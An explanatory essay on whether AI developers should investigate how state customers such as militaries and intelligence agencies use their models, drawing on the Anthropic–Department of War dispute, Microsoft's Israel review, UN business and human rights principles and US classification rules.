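# Should AI developers investigate how sovereign customers actually use their models?

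## What it means to investigate a sovereign customer

In 2025 Microsoft reviewed how Israel's Ministry of Defense was using its cloud and AI services, then switched some of them off for one unit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees about this in September 2025 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior US official alleged in early 2026 that an executive at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked a contractor whether the US military had used Claude in its operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied this, saying that it had not discussed any specific operation with the military and had discussed only routine technical matters with partners.

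Governments buy AI models much as companies do, under agreements that include rules for using them. These rules make up the developer's usage policy. A few are red lines, which prohibit uses that the developer says it won't allow for any customer. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's policy for the US Department of War (DoW, a secondary title of the Department of Defense since September 2025) permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

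A sovereign customer is a state body, such as a ministry, military, police force or intelligence agency, that uses a model under an agreement, directly or through a contractor. Unlike a bank or a hospital, the state writes the law that governs the contract and can classify the evidence of what it did.

### Prompts, logs, weights and classifiers

A large language model such as Claude takes in text and produces text, and it can also carry out tasks when connected to other software. The user's input, such as a question or a batch of intercepted messages to translate, is the prompt, and the model's response is the output. Prompts, outputs and uploaded files together make up the customer content.

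A log is a stored record of a customer's use of the model. A full log contains the prompts and outputs. A minimal log contains only the account, the time and the amount of computing used, so an investigator could tell from it that someone used the model heavily on a certain night, but not why.

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without further help from the developer. A classifier is a separate program that scores prompts or outputs for some kind of harm. The operator can set it up so that a high score blocks the reply, alerts a human reviewer or only adds an entry to a log. Classifiers, filters and similar controls around a model make up its safety stack.

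How much a developer can learn about how a customer uses its model depends largely on where the weights are stored and who operates the systems that run them. If the developer hosts the model, it receives every prompt on computers it controls and can scan the text, refuse a request or close the account. When the customer runs the weights on its own servers, the developer receives only what the customer chooses to send.

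A classified network is a government network for secret information, closed to the public internet and to people without clearance. Developers often can't see how their models are used on one, just as they often can't on a customer's own servers. In the Anthropic case, neither side disputed that the company could not read DoW's prompts, or "access, alter, or shut down" a model once DoW had it running. A monitoring tool on that version of Claude records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them. OpenAI describes a different arrangement for its classified work in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It says that it deploys only through the cloud, runs its own safety stack and keeps staff with security clearances involved, and that this lets it verify its red lines independently. This is OpenAI's own account of a new contract, but it shows that a developer can have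 some view of how its model is used in a classified setting.

### From the developer to the official

Three other organizations, each with its own contract and records, may sit between the people who train a model and the person who uses it.

The developer writes the usage policy and may also have a direct agreement with the state. In July 2025, DoW awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Yet according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department got Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, through partner platforms, and the partners were the ones who agreed to the usage policy that applied there. Anthropic therefore relied on its partners' promises about how their customer would act. The court described the policy as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

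The next party is the cloud provider, which owns the data centers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. The customer contracts with AWS, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs the models in accounts the developers cannot enter. Any log of content is therefore held by AWS. It keeps none for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, unless the customer has an exemption, and that its staff may review them. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to these models, but it gets no copy of the prompts and outputs and does not do the review itself.

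This can change quickly. In June 2026 the rule for the same model was nearly the reverse. Customers had to let AWS pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). These terms are for a commercial service, and a government deployment may have different ones.

Military users often reach a model through a prime contractor, the company that holds the main government contract and builds other firms' products into its system. Palantir's *AIP architecture* describes how the company does this with GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and open models such as Llama. Its *AIP security and privacy* states that no employee of an outside company hosting a model can see customers' prompts, and that the host discards the data as soon as the model has answered. Where those terms hold, neither the developer nor the cloud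 provider has any content to examine, and any remaining records are with the contractor and the agency.

The agency has a contract with the contractor, holds the customer content, and knows what the work was for. The individual official using the model has signed nothing with any of the companies and may be the only person who knows why a particular prompt seemed worth writing. Each party in the chain has a contract with the next, but most of the knowledge about how the model is used stays with the agency and its officials, and very little of it reaches the companies.

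### Four activities that need different access

This section distinguishes four ways of learning what a customer does, because a developer may be able to use one but not another. People tend to call all of them "monitoring".

Abuse monitoring is the automated scanning of prompts and outputs for prohibited use, sometimes followed by human review. It requires access to the content, live or stored, so in practice whoever operates the model does the monitoring. On Bedrock, that is AWS. Monitoring runs all the time, whether or not anyone suspects misuse.

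An inquiry is a question to the customer or its contractor about a particular use. It requires no technical access, only someone who is willing and permitted to answer. Some suppliers make such inquiries routinely. If AWS's systems detect a possible violation, the company may email the account holder to ask about the use, and it may suspend an account that does not respond, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The alleged question about the Maduro raid was also an inquiry, though a far more sensitive one. The weakness of an inquiry is that the developer learns only what the other side chooses to tell it, and if the true answer is secret, the contractor may have no right to give it.

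An investigation is a structured effort to establish how a customer used a product, from records, interviews or content. It can be done without examining content. Microsoft's review used the company's own business records about the customer, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and Smith wrote that the company never opened the ministry's files. The records showed the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, which supported elements of what *The Guardian* had reported about the surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. But usage records cannot show what a stored file contains, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

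An audit is an inspection by an outsider, against a set standard, with a right to see the records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on controlling access to the computing power that trains AI, proposes that regulators inspect cloud providers' customer-identity records, usage logs and system configurations. An audit of a sovereign customer would need similar rights, granted by contract or by law, and on a classified network the auditor would also need security clearance. Hiring outsiders does not turn an investigation into an audit. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for its second review, but Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* shows that the firm worked for Microsoft and relied on Microsoft's own data.

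### Who the customer is and what it does

Banks have dealt with this problem for longer. Under the international standard on money laundering, a bank must verify a client's identity, find out who really owns the company behind an account and, as a separate duty, understand the purpose of the relationship, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025). US rules also require continuing scrutiny after the account is open. According to *Provable Compliance* (2026), they set no fixed timetable for reviewing the customer again; the timing depends on new information about risk and on ordinary monitoring.

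Export controls similarly distinguish between the end user and the end use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that chip exporters ask buyers how they intend to use the chips and collect signed statements that rule out military purposes. These statements record the buyer's intention on the day of sale, but they are not evidence of how the buyer used the chips a year later.

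A bank's usual difficulty is establishing who a customer is, because money launderers hide their identities. Most sovereign customers are already known. An identity check on a defense ministry will turn up nothing surprising, so nearly all the uncertainty is about how it uses the model. Banks also see their clients' transactions in the course of handling them, and the law requires them to look. A developer whose model runs inside someone else's network doesn't see how the customer uses it.

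A developer can learn more than a customer's name without reading the content of its use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud providers would count the chip-hours a customer uses and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without seeing data or code. Counting works when the amount of computing is the concern, as in training very large models. It works less well for enforcing a usage policy, because an agency could break a rule against surveillance with a modest number of prompts, while a huge volume of traffic might just be translation.

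### Four cases

An army that uses a model through a contractor is a sovereign customer, because the definition covers indirect use. But the developer may have no contract with the army for that use and no logs from it. The developer can question the contractor and review its own dealings with the contractor. It can investigate further only if terms negotiated before the deployment allow it. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Gov.

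A police force on an ordinary enterprise plan is still a sovereign customer. If the developer hosts the model, it can monitor the force's account as it would a retailer's, within the terms of the plan. Restrictions written for businesses in general can then apply to core police work. In guidance for public bodies, AWS lists surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing among the uses that model providers prohibit outright or allow only by approved exception. Defense bodies also buy on ordinary commercial terms. Microsoft (2025), for example, called its dealings with Israel's Ministry of Defense a "standard commercial relationship."

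Ordinary safeguards can also interfere with legitimate public work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. Presumably they had to discuss what the agency needed the model for, so discussing use can help the customer as well as the supplier.

The third case is a foreign ministry that runs the weights on its own servers. Microsoft has said that it has no visibility into its software on customers' machines, and the same is true of a developer whose model runs on a customer's servers. If the ministry bought a license, the developer has invoices, perhaps some support tickets, and an address where it can send questions. If the ministry downloaded publicly released weights, the only agreement is the public license, and the developer may not know that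 the ministry uses the model at all. The definition only just covers this situation, and there is hardly a customer relationship to investigate.

In the last case, an intelligence officer opens an account under a false name. The officer has accepted the terms of service, but the agency hasn't agreed to anything. Under the definition used here, the agency is a state user of the model but not a sovereign customer, and the developer can treat the account like any other that breaks the rules. The developer hosts the model and may hold the account's full content. It lacks only the user's identity, which it would have known from the start with a declared state customer. If monitoring eventually leads back to an agency, the developer will have learned about a state's conduct without setting out to investigate a state.

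### The question

If a developer restricts how a state may use its model, should it find out what the state actually does with it, and if so, by which of these means? The first argument for investigating is that a ban on mass surveillance that nobody checks relies on the customer's word, and a breach would harm people who were never party to the contract.

A company can commit both to restricting how customers use its technology and to keeping their content confidential, although confidentiality makes misuse harder to investigate. Smith said Microsoft's principles are that it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that, in this kind of investigation, it does not open customers' content to check for such use. Secrecy law also limits what states can disclose, and telling a supplier which tools a force used, and when, creates operational risk.

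The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues that a vendor that can withhold or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it intends no sabotage. This objection is stronger against a company that wants to approve each operation than against one that only asks afterwards what happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly accepted that the department makes the military decisions.

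DoW, however, cited the alleged question among its reasons for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of procurement for national security systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in August 2026 that the department's actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different statute, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer considering asking the U.S. military such a question therefore cannot yet know what the government may lawfully do to it in response.

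## The argument that developers have a duty to find out

Three claims together imply that a developer has a duty to find out how a state uses its model. The first is that a supplier shares responsibility for serious, foreseeable harm that customers do with its product. The second is that the supplier cannot meet that responsibility without knowing enough about how customers use the product. The third is that it can learn this without giving up too much.

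If the developer has the responsibility but no practical way to learn what it needs to know, it would have to meet that responsibility in some other way, by changing the contract, supplying a more limited model or turning the customer down. A developer that pleads ignorance therefore still has to explain why it made the sale.

### Responsibility for what customers do

A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife isn't to blame for a stabbing, unless the buyer was making threats during the sale. Language models also have many harmless uses, and a developer can predict little from a ministry's purchase alone. Harm becomes foreseeable when the supplier knows more about the customer and the work, for instance that the buyer is an army at war. Developers have also named some of the harms themselves, and a company that prohibits mass domestic surveillance with its models can hardly argue later that nobody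 could have foreseen it.

The main international standard on what companies owe to people affected by their business is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Principle 13 distinguishes between causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. A company causes harm when its own activities do the damage, for example if a developer's staff ran an unlawful surveillance system themselves. It contributes when it helps someone else do the damage, for example by adapting a model so that a police force can pick out members of a religious minority. It is directly linked when a business partner does the damage with the company's product and the company has not contributed. A developer would normally be directly linked if an agency bought its general-purpose model through a contractor and used it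 to compile lists of dissidents.

Under the United Nations commentary, business relationships include those with state bodies, so selling to a government does not exempt a developer. A company's activities also include its omissions. A developer that learns of an abuse and keeps supplying the same service could arguably move from being linked to the harm to contributing to it.

Under Principle 19, a company that causes harm should stop. One that contributes to harm should stop contributing and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the other party's wrongful practices, to reduce whatever harm remains. A company that is only linked to the harm has to weigh how much leverage it has, how crucial the relationship is to its business, how severe the abuse is, and whether leaving would itself hurt people. If it has no leverage and can't gain any, it should consider ending the relationship.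 A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show what it is doing about it.

A company needs human rights due diligence to know which of these situations it is in. Principle 17 describes this as a continuing process of assessing actual and possible harm, acting on the findings, tracking the results and telling outsiders about them. It should start as early as possible, because the terms of a contract can raise or lower the risk before anyone uses the product.

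None of this is legally binding on companies. The United Nations text states that it creates no new obligations under international law. It describes the responsibility to respect human rights as a global standard of expected conduct, which applies in addition to national law and whether or not the state concerned meets its own obligations. The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, have a similar status, and the UN commentary calls them soft law. Governments recommend them to companies, and the countries that adhere to them run contact points that hear complaints but cannot impose penalties. The human rights chapter of the Guidelines closely follows the UN Principles, so the Guidelines add a place to complain more than a different duty for developers.

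Other rules are binding. Human rights treaties bind the state that buys the model, a usage policy binds whoever signed it, and criminal law binds the supplier. Most countries prohibit complicity in a crime, and a number of them can hold companies criminally liable for it. According to the United Nations commentary, the weight of international criminal case law defines aiding and abetting as knowingly giving practical assistance or encouragement that has a substantial effect on the crime. A model that helped an army choose civilians to attack could well count as practical assistance. Whether the developer was complicit would then depend heavily on what it knew.

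How long the responsibility lasts depends on the kind of sale. A company that sells a machine outright makes one decision, which can fairly be judged by what it could foresee at the time. A company in a continuing relationship keeps making decisions, so under Principle 18 it should reassess the risks before major changes, when conditions around the customer change, and periodically for as long as the relationship lasts. A developer that hosts a model for a police force is in a continuing relationship because its own computers produce each answer. When a foreign ministry downloads a developer's published weights, the transaction is close to a one-off sale.

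Classified deployments such as Claude Gov fall somewhere in between. Anthropic cannot access a model that DoW is already running. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic also cannot update one like ordinary software. To improve the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. Each time, Anthropic decides again whether to supply the department, and it has a natural opportunity to ask how the previous model was used.

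### How much is enough to know

Under Principle 18, companies should try to understand the effects on specific people in a specific setting. A mining company can do this by talking to the villagers next to its mine, but a developer can't do it for a secret military operation. Assessing those effects would also amount to reviewing the operation itself. The United Nations text allows for some of this difficulty. Companies that can't consult the people affected should look for reasonable alternatives, such as consulting independent experts and human rights defenders, and companies with very many business relationships can concentrate on those where the risk is greatest.

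A more realistic standard is that the developer should know enough to tell whether a customer's use falls into a prohibited category. For autonomous weapons, it could ask whether a person approves each strike. For surveillance, it could ask whether the agency runs the model over bulk data about its own residents, and under what legal authority. The answers might still be secret, but they need not include a target, a place or a date, so they would reveal far less than an account of an operation.

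A developer can sometimes do without even this much. If a classifier reliably blocked a prohibited use, the developer wouldn't need to know who had tried it. This could work for obviously dangerous requests, such as asking how to make a nerve agent. It works poorly for surveillance, where the harm often depends on where the data came from and what the agency will do with the result.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two US civil liberties groups, filed a motion and an attached brief supporting Anthropic in the federal appeals court in Washington (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). They describe a government agency that buys records of the movements of thousands of cellphones, with no names attached. An AI system can connect the phones to names faster than any person, add other records and build a detailed picture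 of each owner's life. Much of this could look like ordinary data matching to a classifier that sees one prompt at a time, and Claude Gov's monitoring tool cannot block anything. This makes it hard to deny that a developer needs to know when its model is used for surveillance.

The developer also needs to define what it is asking about. The ACLU and CDT point to press reports that Anthropic had not objected to its models being used on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' communications. They say this raises questions about where the company had drawn its line on mass domestic surveillance. If the developer and the agency define the term differently, the agency can truthfully say it does no mass domestic surveillance, even if it uses the model for something the developer would count as such.

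### What finding out costs

A developer can easily read its own business records, ask the contractor, or write reporting duties into the agreement before deployment. Reading customer content or keeping cleared staff on a classified network takes much more effort. Secrecy law limits what officials may answer, and in the United States a developer that asks may also face retaliation. The argument itself also faces two objections, that a developer might be better off not knowing and that it might be unable to do anything sensible with the knowledge.

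Liability can discourage developers from investigating. If complicity depends on knowledge, every answer a developer receives could become evidence against it, and a cautious lawyer might advise it not to ask. A legal rule that rewards suppliers for not asking defeats its own purpose. The doctrine of willful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge, is a partial remedy. The US Supreme Court set out a demanding version in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. A developer that received detailed reports of abuse and told its staff not to look into them might meet that test. Much of the incentive not to ask remains, however, because the doctrine does not cover a developer that never considered the question.

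Investigating how its models are used can also protect a company. According to the United Nations commentary, due diligence should help a company answer legal claims by showing that it took every reasonable step to avoid involvement in an abuse, although the company shouldn't assume that this will fully absolve it.

US suppliers' risk of civil suits over abuses abroad fell sharply in June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The plaintiffs, adherents of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China persecutes, alleged that the networking company Cisco had developed surveillance technology that let China identify and apprehend them because of their religious beliefs. An appeals court had allowed claims of aiding and abetting to go ahead, but the Supreme Court rejected them. As White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*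 explains, the Court held that neither of the statutes the plaintiffs relied on, the Alien Tort Statute and the Torture Victim Protection Act, lets private parties sue for aiding and abetting. It also barred courts from recognizing any new claims for violations of international norms under the Alien Tort Statute, closing what Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026) describes as an opening left by a 2004 decision.

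The ruling weakens the excuse that knowing how customers use a product is too legally risky. It also removes a reason to find out, because victims abroad have lost one way to win damages from a supplier that didn't investigate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* criticizes the decision for ending any effective examination under federal law of whether Cisco helped with the repression. Criminal law and foreign courts remain, and the majority suggested that the political branches or other international actors might provide redress. Still, a US developer's own commitments are now more likely to give it a strong reason to investigate than the fear of being sued.

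A developer that investigates may also misjudge what it finds. Whether an air strike is lawful can depend on what the commander knew about the target, how many civilians were nearby and what alternatives there were. A developer that reads a few prompts, or hears one remark from a contractor, has almost none of this information. It might raise an alarm over a lawful operation or be reassured about an unlawful one.

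This objection is convincing against a developer that wants to judge operations, but it has less force against questions about the category of use. Someone with no military training can understand that a system fires without human approval, even though only a specialist could say whether a particular strike was proportionate. For cases that depend on context, the United Nations advises bringing in independent experts, and the reason to do so is stronger when the situation is more complex. On a classified network, those experts would need clearance too.

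### Who decides how a state uses force

Elected governments decide when to use force, and they answer for it afterwards to voters, legislatures and courts. Nobody chose a developer's executives for that role, and voters cannot remove them, so a company that questions operations takes a power it was never given, however good its motives. If a military depends on a few suppliers, even a polite question about a recent raid can make an official wonder whether a poor answer will affect future supply. Commanders may avoid lawful and useful applications so that they don't have to explain them to a vendor. And if the model's developer may ask questions, so may the makers of the satellites and the radios, each with its own idea of what is acceptable.

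The Trump administration put this more bluntly. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was ordering Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that the armed forces' destiny was not for "unelected tech executives" to decide. Three days earlier, he had told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that he had other vendors who would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote in a memo that Anthropic had claimed a role in approving operational decisions, and that its leadership had made matters worse by questioning a permitted use of its technology while military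 operations were under way.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute concedes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks it may not benefit from being embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026), the institute's chief legal affairs officer, objects to control of national defense resting on a "private permission structure".

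The appeals court that upheld the separate designation took a related view. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the court that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The human rights standards strengthen this objection in one respect. A company that follows Principle 19 acts on what it learns by using its leverage to change what its customer does, and it considers leaving if that fails. A defense official who reads the Principles could reasonably conclude that a supplier's questions are the start of an attempt to influence policy.

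### Asking, refusing and vetoing

Finding out how a model was used is different from forbidding that use. Amodei stated publicly in February 2026 that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California referred to an Anthropic executive's alleged question to a contractor as the Operation Incident. The government's record of it did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. The court concluded that a vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions.

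The difference between asking and vetoing is less clear in another part of the record. When Michael had to explain the "approval role", he cited a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for authorization to make an exception to a red line. The court described this as an offer to permit exceptions, and Anthropic may well have meant it as flexibility. But a supplier that can grant or refuse an exception during an operation has a say in that operation. A fixed rule with questions afterwards avoids this, so a developer that wants to ask questions without appearing to command would do better to have fewer exceptions.

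The developer can still refuse to supply the next model, and Thayer accepts that freedom to decline business. Amodei repeatedly offered to help DoW move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. But a refusal may affect a military with few good alternatives much as a veto would.

The government had also been using Claude under Anthropic's red lines for some time before DoW began asking the company to remove its restrictions in fall 2025. Anthropic took no power from DoW, which bought on stated terms and was free to choose another supplier. But a customer can accept a limit without agreeing to let the supplier check it. The government's consent therefore supports Anthropic's right to have the red lines more strongly than its claim to an answer when it asks whether the department is keeping to them.

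Developers can also contribute knowledge of how their models fail, which officials may lack. Amodei told Michael by email that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' behavior, including their failure modes, and not from second-guessing the department's operational expertise. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that, in domestic surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that such risks increase when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

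The department has its own expertise and tests each new model with prompts that imitate real uses. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises those tests. But the tests cover only the uses that someone anticipated. If officials later use the model differently, the developer may be the first to recognize a known weakness, provided it hears about the change. This is the least political reason for a developer to ask how its model is used, and a commander who cares about reliability has reason to welcome the question.

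### Where the law lags behind

The Department of War wanted Anthropic to accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits. Such a clause is a good safeguard if the law already forbids the uses people fear. The ACLU and CDT argue that US law often doesn't forbid those uses when it comes to AI surveillance.

They start with data that agencies buy. A 1986 statute requires a warrant, court order or subpoena before the government can obtain certain data from communications companies, but it doesn't cover data brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of DoW, has acknowledged that it bought location data from smartphones in the United States for two and a half years. Its staff need only the agency's internal approval to search the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant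 to obtain seven days of a person's past phone locations. The agency regards that decision as narrow and not addressing purchases.

Government lawyers have also stretched the laws that do apply. The National Security Agency collected records of nearly every phone call to, from or within the United States for almost a decade under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The government's theory was that a small part of the records might turn out to be useful. The ACLU and CDT expect similar arguments for AI, since a model's ability to find hidden patterns could make any large dataset seem relevant.

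The brief comes from groups that have fought government surveillance in court for years. It gives good evidence of how much the law allows, but much less evidence that DoW is using language models in this way. The groups acknowledge that the public knows relatively little about the government's current use of AI tools.

A defender of the government could accept all of this and reply that Congress should close gaps in the law, and that a developer that fills them with its own rules is still deciding policy without a mandate. That criticism is fair when a company tries to write rules for everyone, but it is less persuasive against a contract limit, which applies to one company's product and which the customer can reject. The gaps also matter for enforcement. A court, an inspector or a legislative committee may have grounds to act when an agency breaks a statute, but if the agency breaks only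 the developer's red line, the developer may be the only party with a reason to check.

### Unelected governments and lawbreaking ones

The argument for deferring to elected officials is much weaker when the officials are unelected. If the allegations against Cisco were true, Chinese voters could not have removed the officials who ran the persecution. An authoritarian government can still invoke its sovereignty, but sovereignty does not entitle it to a foreign company's product on whatever terms it likes. The other objections still apply. A developer understands a foreign security service's operations even less well than those of its own government, and a service that persecutes people will have few scruples about lying to a supplier. Asking questions could also expose whoever provided the evidence. Under Principle 21, what companies communicate about their human rights impacts must not put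 the people affected at risk.

When the customer is an authoritarian government, it is easy to establish that the developer bears some responsibility for how its model is used, but hard for the developer to find out what that use is. The developer should therefore be more willing to refuse the sale than to plan an inquiry afterward. It would be awkward, though, for companies to question only the governments they consider illegitimate. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights avoid this problem because they apply to all states and companies, and the amount of due diligence they require depends on the risk of severe harm.

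Thayer's objection, as he words it, covers only lawful operations, but democracies sometimes break their own laws, and the executive branch may decide in secret what is lawful. The ACLU and CDT cite StellarWind, the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping program after September 11, and the CIA's torture program. In both cases, lawyers in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, approved the activity in secret. Independent critics examined the lawyers' reasoning only after the memos became public years later, and widely rejected it. Voters cannot hold officials to account for a program they have never heard of. Courts often cannot intervene either, because people who sue have trouble proving that the government spied on them, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to have the case dismissed.

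A developer could rarely expose a program like that. It wouldn't have seen the memos, and an official who believed them could sincerely assure it that everything was lawful. The developer could ask which legal authority the agency relied on and treat a refusal to answer as a warning. But someone with clearance and legal standing would have to examine that authority to decide whether it was sound.

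Even a government that obeys its own laws answers mainly to its own voters, and many of the people its armed forces and intelligence agencies affect are foreigners who can't vote. By this reasoning, a developer has the most cause to worry about people abroad. Anthropic's surveillance red line instead protects Americans, while its DoW policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. A defender could answer that mass surveillance at home deserves a special rule because it damages the elections and open debate that keep a government accountable. That is a good reason for the red line, but it leaves foreigners relying on the laws of war and the customer's restraint.

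### What makes the duty stronger or weaker

The severity of the possible harm matters most. Under Principle 14, severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. An official can correct a badly drafted letter, but nobody can remedy a wrongful killing. According to the ACLU and CDT, police in the United States are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested at least 12 people after relying on mistaken facial recognition matches. A wrongful arrest falls between the letter and the killing, since a court can release the person but cannot give back the time in jail. A developer has no general duty to study how a ministry writes its letters, but its duty to find out is much stronger where a model helps decide whom the state detains or kills.

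Continuing control also strengthens the duty. OpenAI, which says it runs its own safety stack for its classified work, can be expected to notice more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. But tying the duty to control gives developers an incentive to design services in which they see nothing. Ignorance that a developer chose shouldn't fully excuse it, particularly when it could have negotiated for reports or summary figures at the start. A developer that published its weights years ago and has had no dealings with the user since has a better excuse.

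Credible evidence can turn a general duty to be careful into a duty to investigate a particular customer. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) argued that years of reporting by rights groups, the United Nations and the press had given Microsoft ample reason for heightened due diligence on its business with Israeli authorities. It based this on the UN Principles, which Microsoft publicly endorses and under which the risk of gross abuses is higher in conflict zones. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for Microsoft to suspend any services that contributed to abuses, but a company can take a campaigner's evidence seriously without accepting its conclusions. A report can justify an investigation without proving abuse, but it should be specific enough to check, naming a unit, a product or a period. It carries more weight if it rests on documents or on several independent sources. If a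 developer has only a rumor, routine questions to the contractor are probably enough. A detailed report that an army is using a hosted model to select people for attack without human review would justify an immediate investigation.

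## Confidentiality, classification and operational security

Even a developer with good reason to investigate may have to leave much of the evidence unexamined. It has probably promised its customers not to read their files, and secrecy law may forbid people who know how the model is used from telling the developer. Investigating can also endanger an operation, even where the contract and the law allow it. These reasons should be considered separately because a developer can rewrite its own promises, but only a government can change its secrecy laws or release its secrets.

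### The promise to every customer

Under a typical business contract for cloud or AI services, the customer owns its content, the supplier may use it only to run the service, and the supplier's staff may look at it only for narrow reasons, such as fixing a fault. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation supports this by requiring a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf to do so only on the customer's documented instructions. It lets the customer audit the supplier but gives the supplier no matching right. A supplier that thinks an instruction breaks data protection law must tell the customer. The regulation doesn't cover national security work, so an intelligence agency has to rely more on its contract.

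Microsoft said it did not open the Israeli defense ministry's files because it respects its customers' privacy rights, citing privacy as a fundamental right. That reasoning fits a ministry poorly, because the fundamental right to privacy protects people, including the Palestinians whose phone calls the ministry had allegedly stored. Their privacy is not a clear reason to open the files, though, since an investigator who played the recordings would intrude on it again.

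The commercial reason is stronger. A hospital or a foreign ministry can't judge from outside whether a supplier had good grounds for reading another customer's files. It learns only that the supplier reads files when it thinks it has good grounds. Foreign governments also worry about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities order a US provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A supplier has less to hand over if it cannot read its customers' content.

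It is hard to say how many customers would leave over content review. Amazon's staff may review stored prompts to Claude Fable 5, and customers who use the model on those terms have accepted this. Reading content without having disclosed it in the terms would probably do the most damage. A developer that wants the option to review a government's content should therefore write this into the agreement before the government sends any, and expect some governments to buy elsewhere.

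### Clearances and need-to-know

A supplier cannot waive classification. Under US federal regulations, information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave (eCFR, *Acronyms and Definitions*). The rules for companies that handle such information are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

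A company first needs a facility clearance, which applies to the company rather than to a building. Anthropic received one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Each employee who will see classified information then needs a personnel clearance. To see a particular file, the employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that the employee requires the information for work essential to a classified contract or program. Someone who already has authorized access to the information decides whether the employee has a need to know.

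A developer may find it harder to establish a need to know than to get a clearance. Checking whether an agency follows a usage policy isn't obviously essential to a contract for supplying a model, so an executive with a Top Secret clearance who wants to check because the company has published red lines may have no need to know. The executive would have a much better claim if the contract made verification one of the developer's tasks.

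eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information* sets out whom a contractor may tell. It may share classified information with its own cleared employees and with cleared subcontractors when the work requires it. It may not take one agency's secrets to another agency without permission from the agency that controls them. Foreign persons may receive them only if the contract provides for this and the agency agrees in writing. Even lawyers hired solely to represent the company in a court case need specific authorization.

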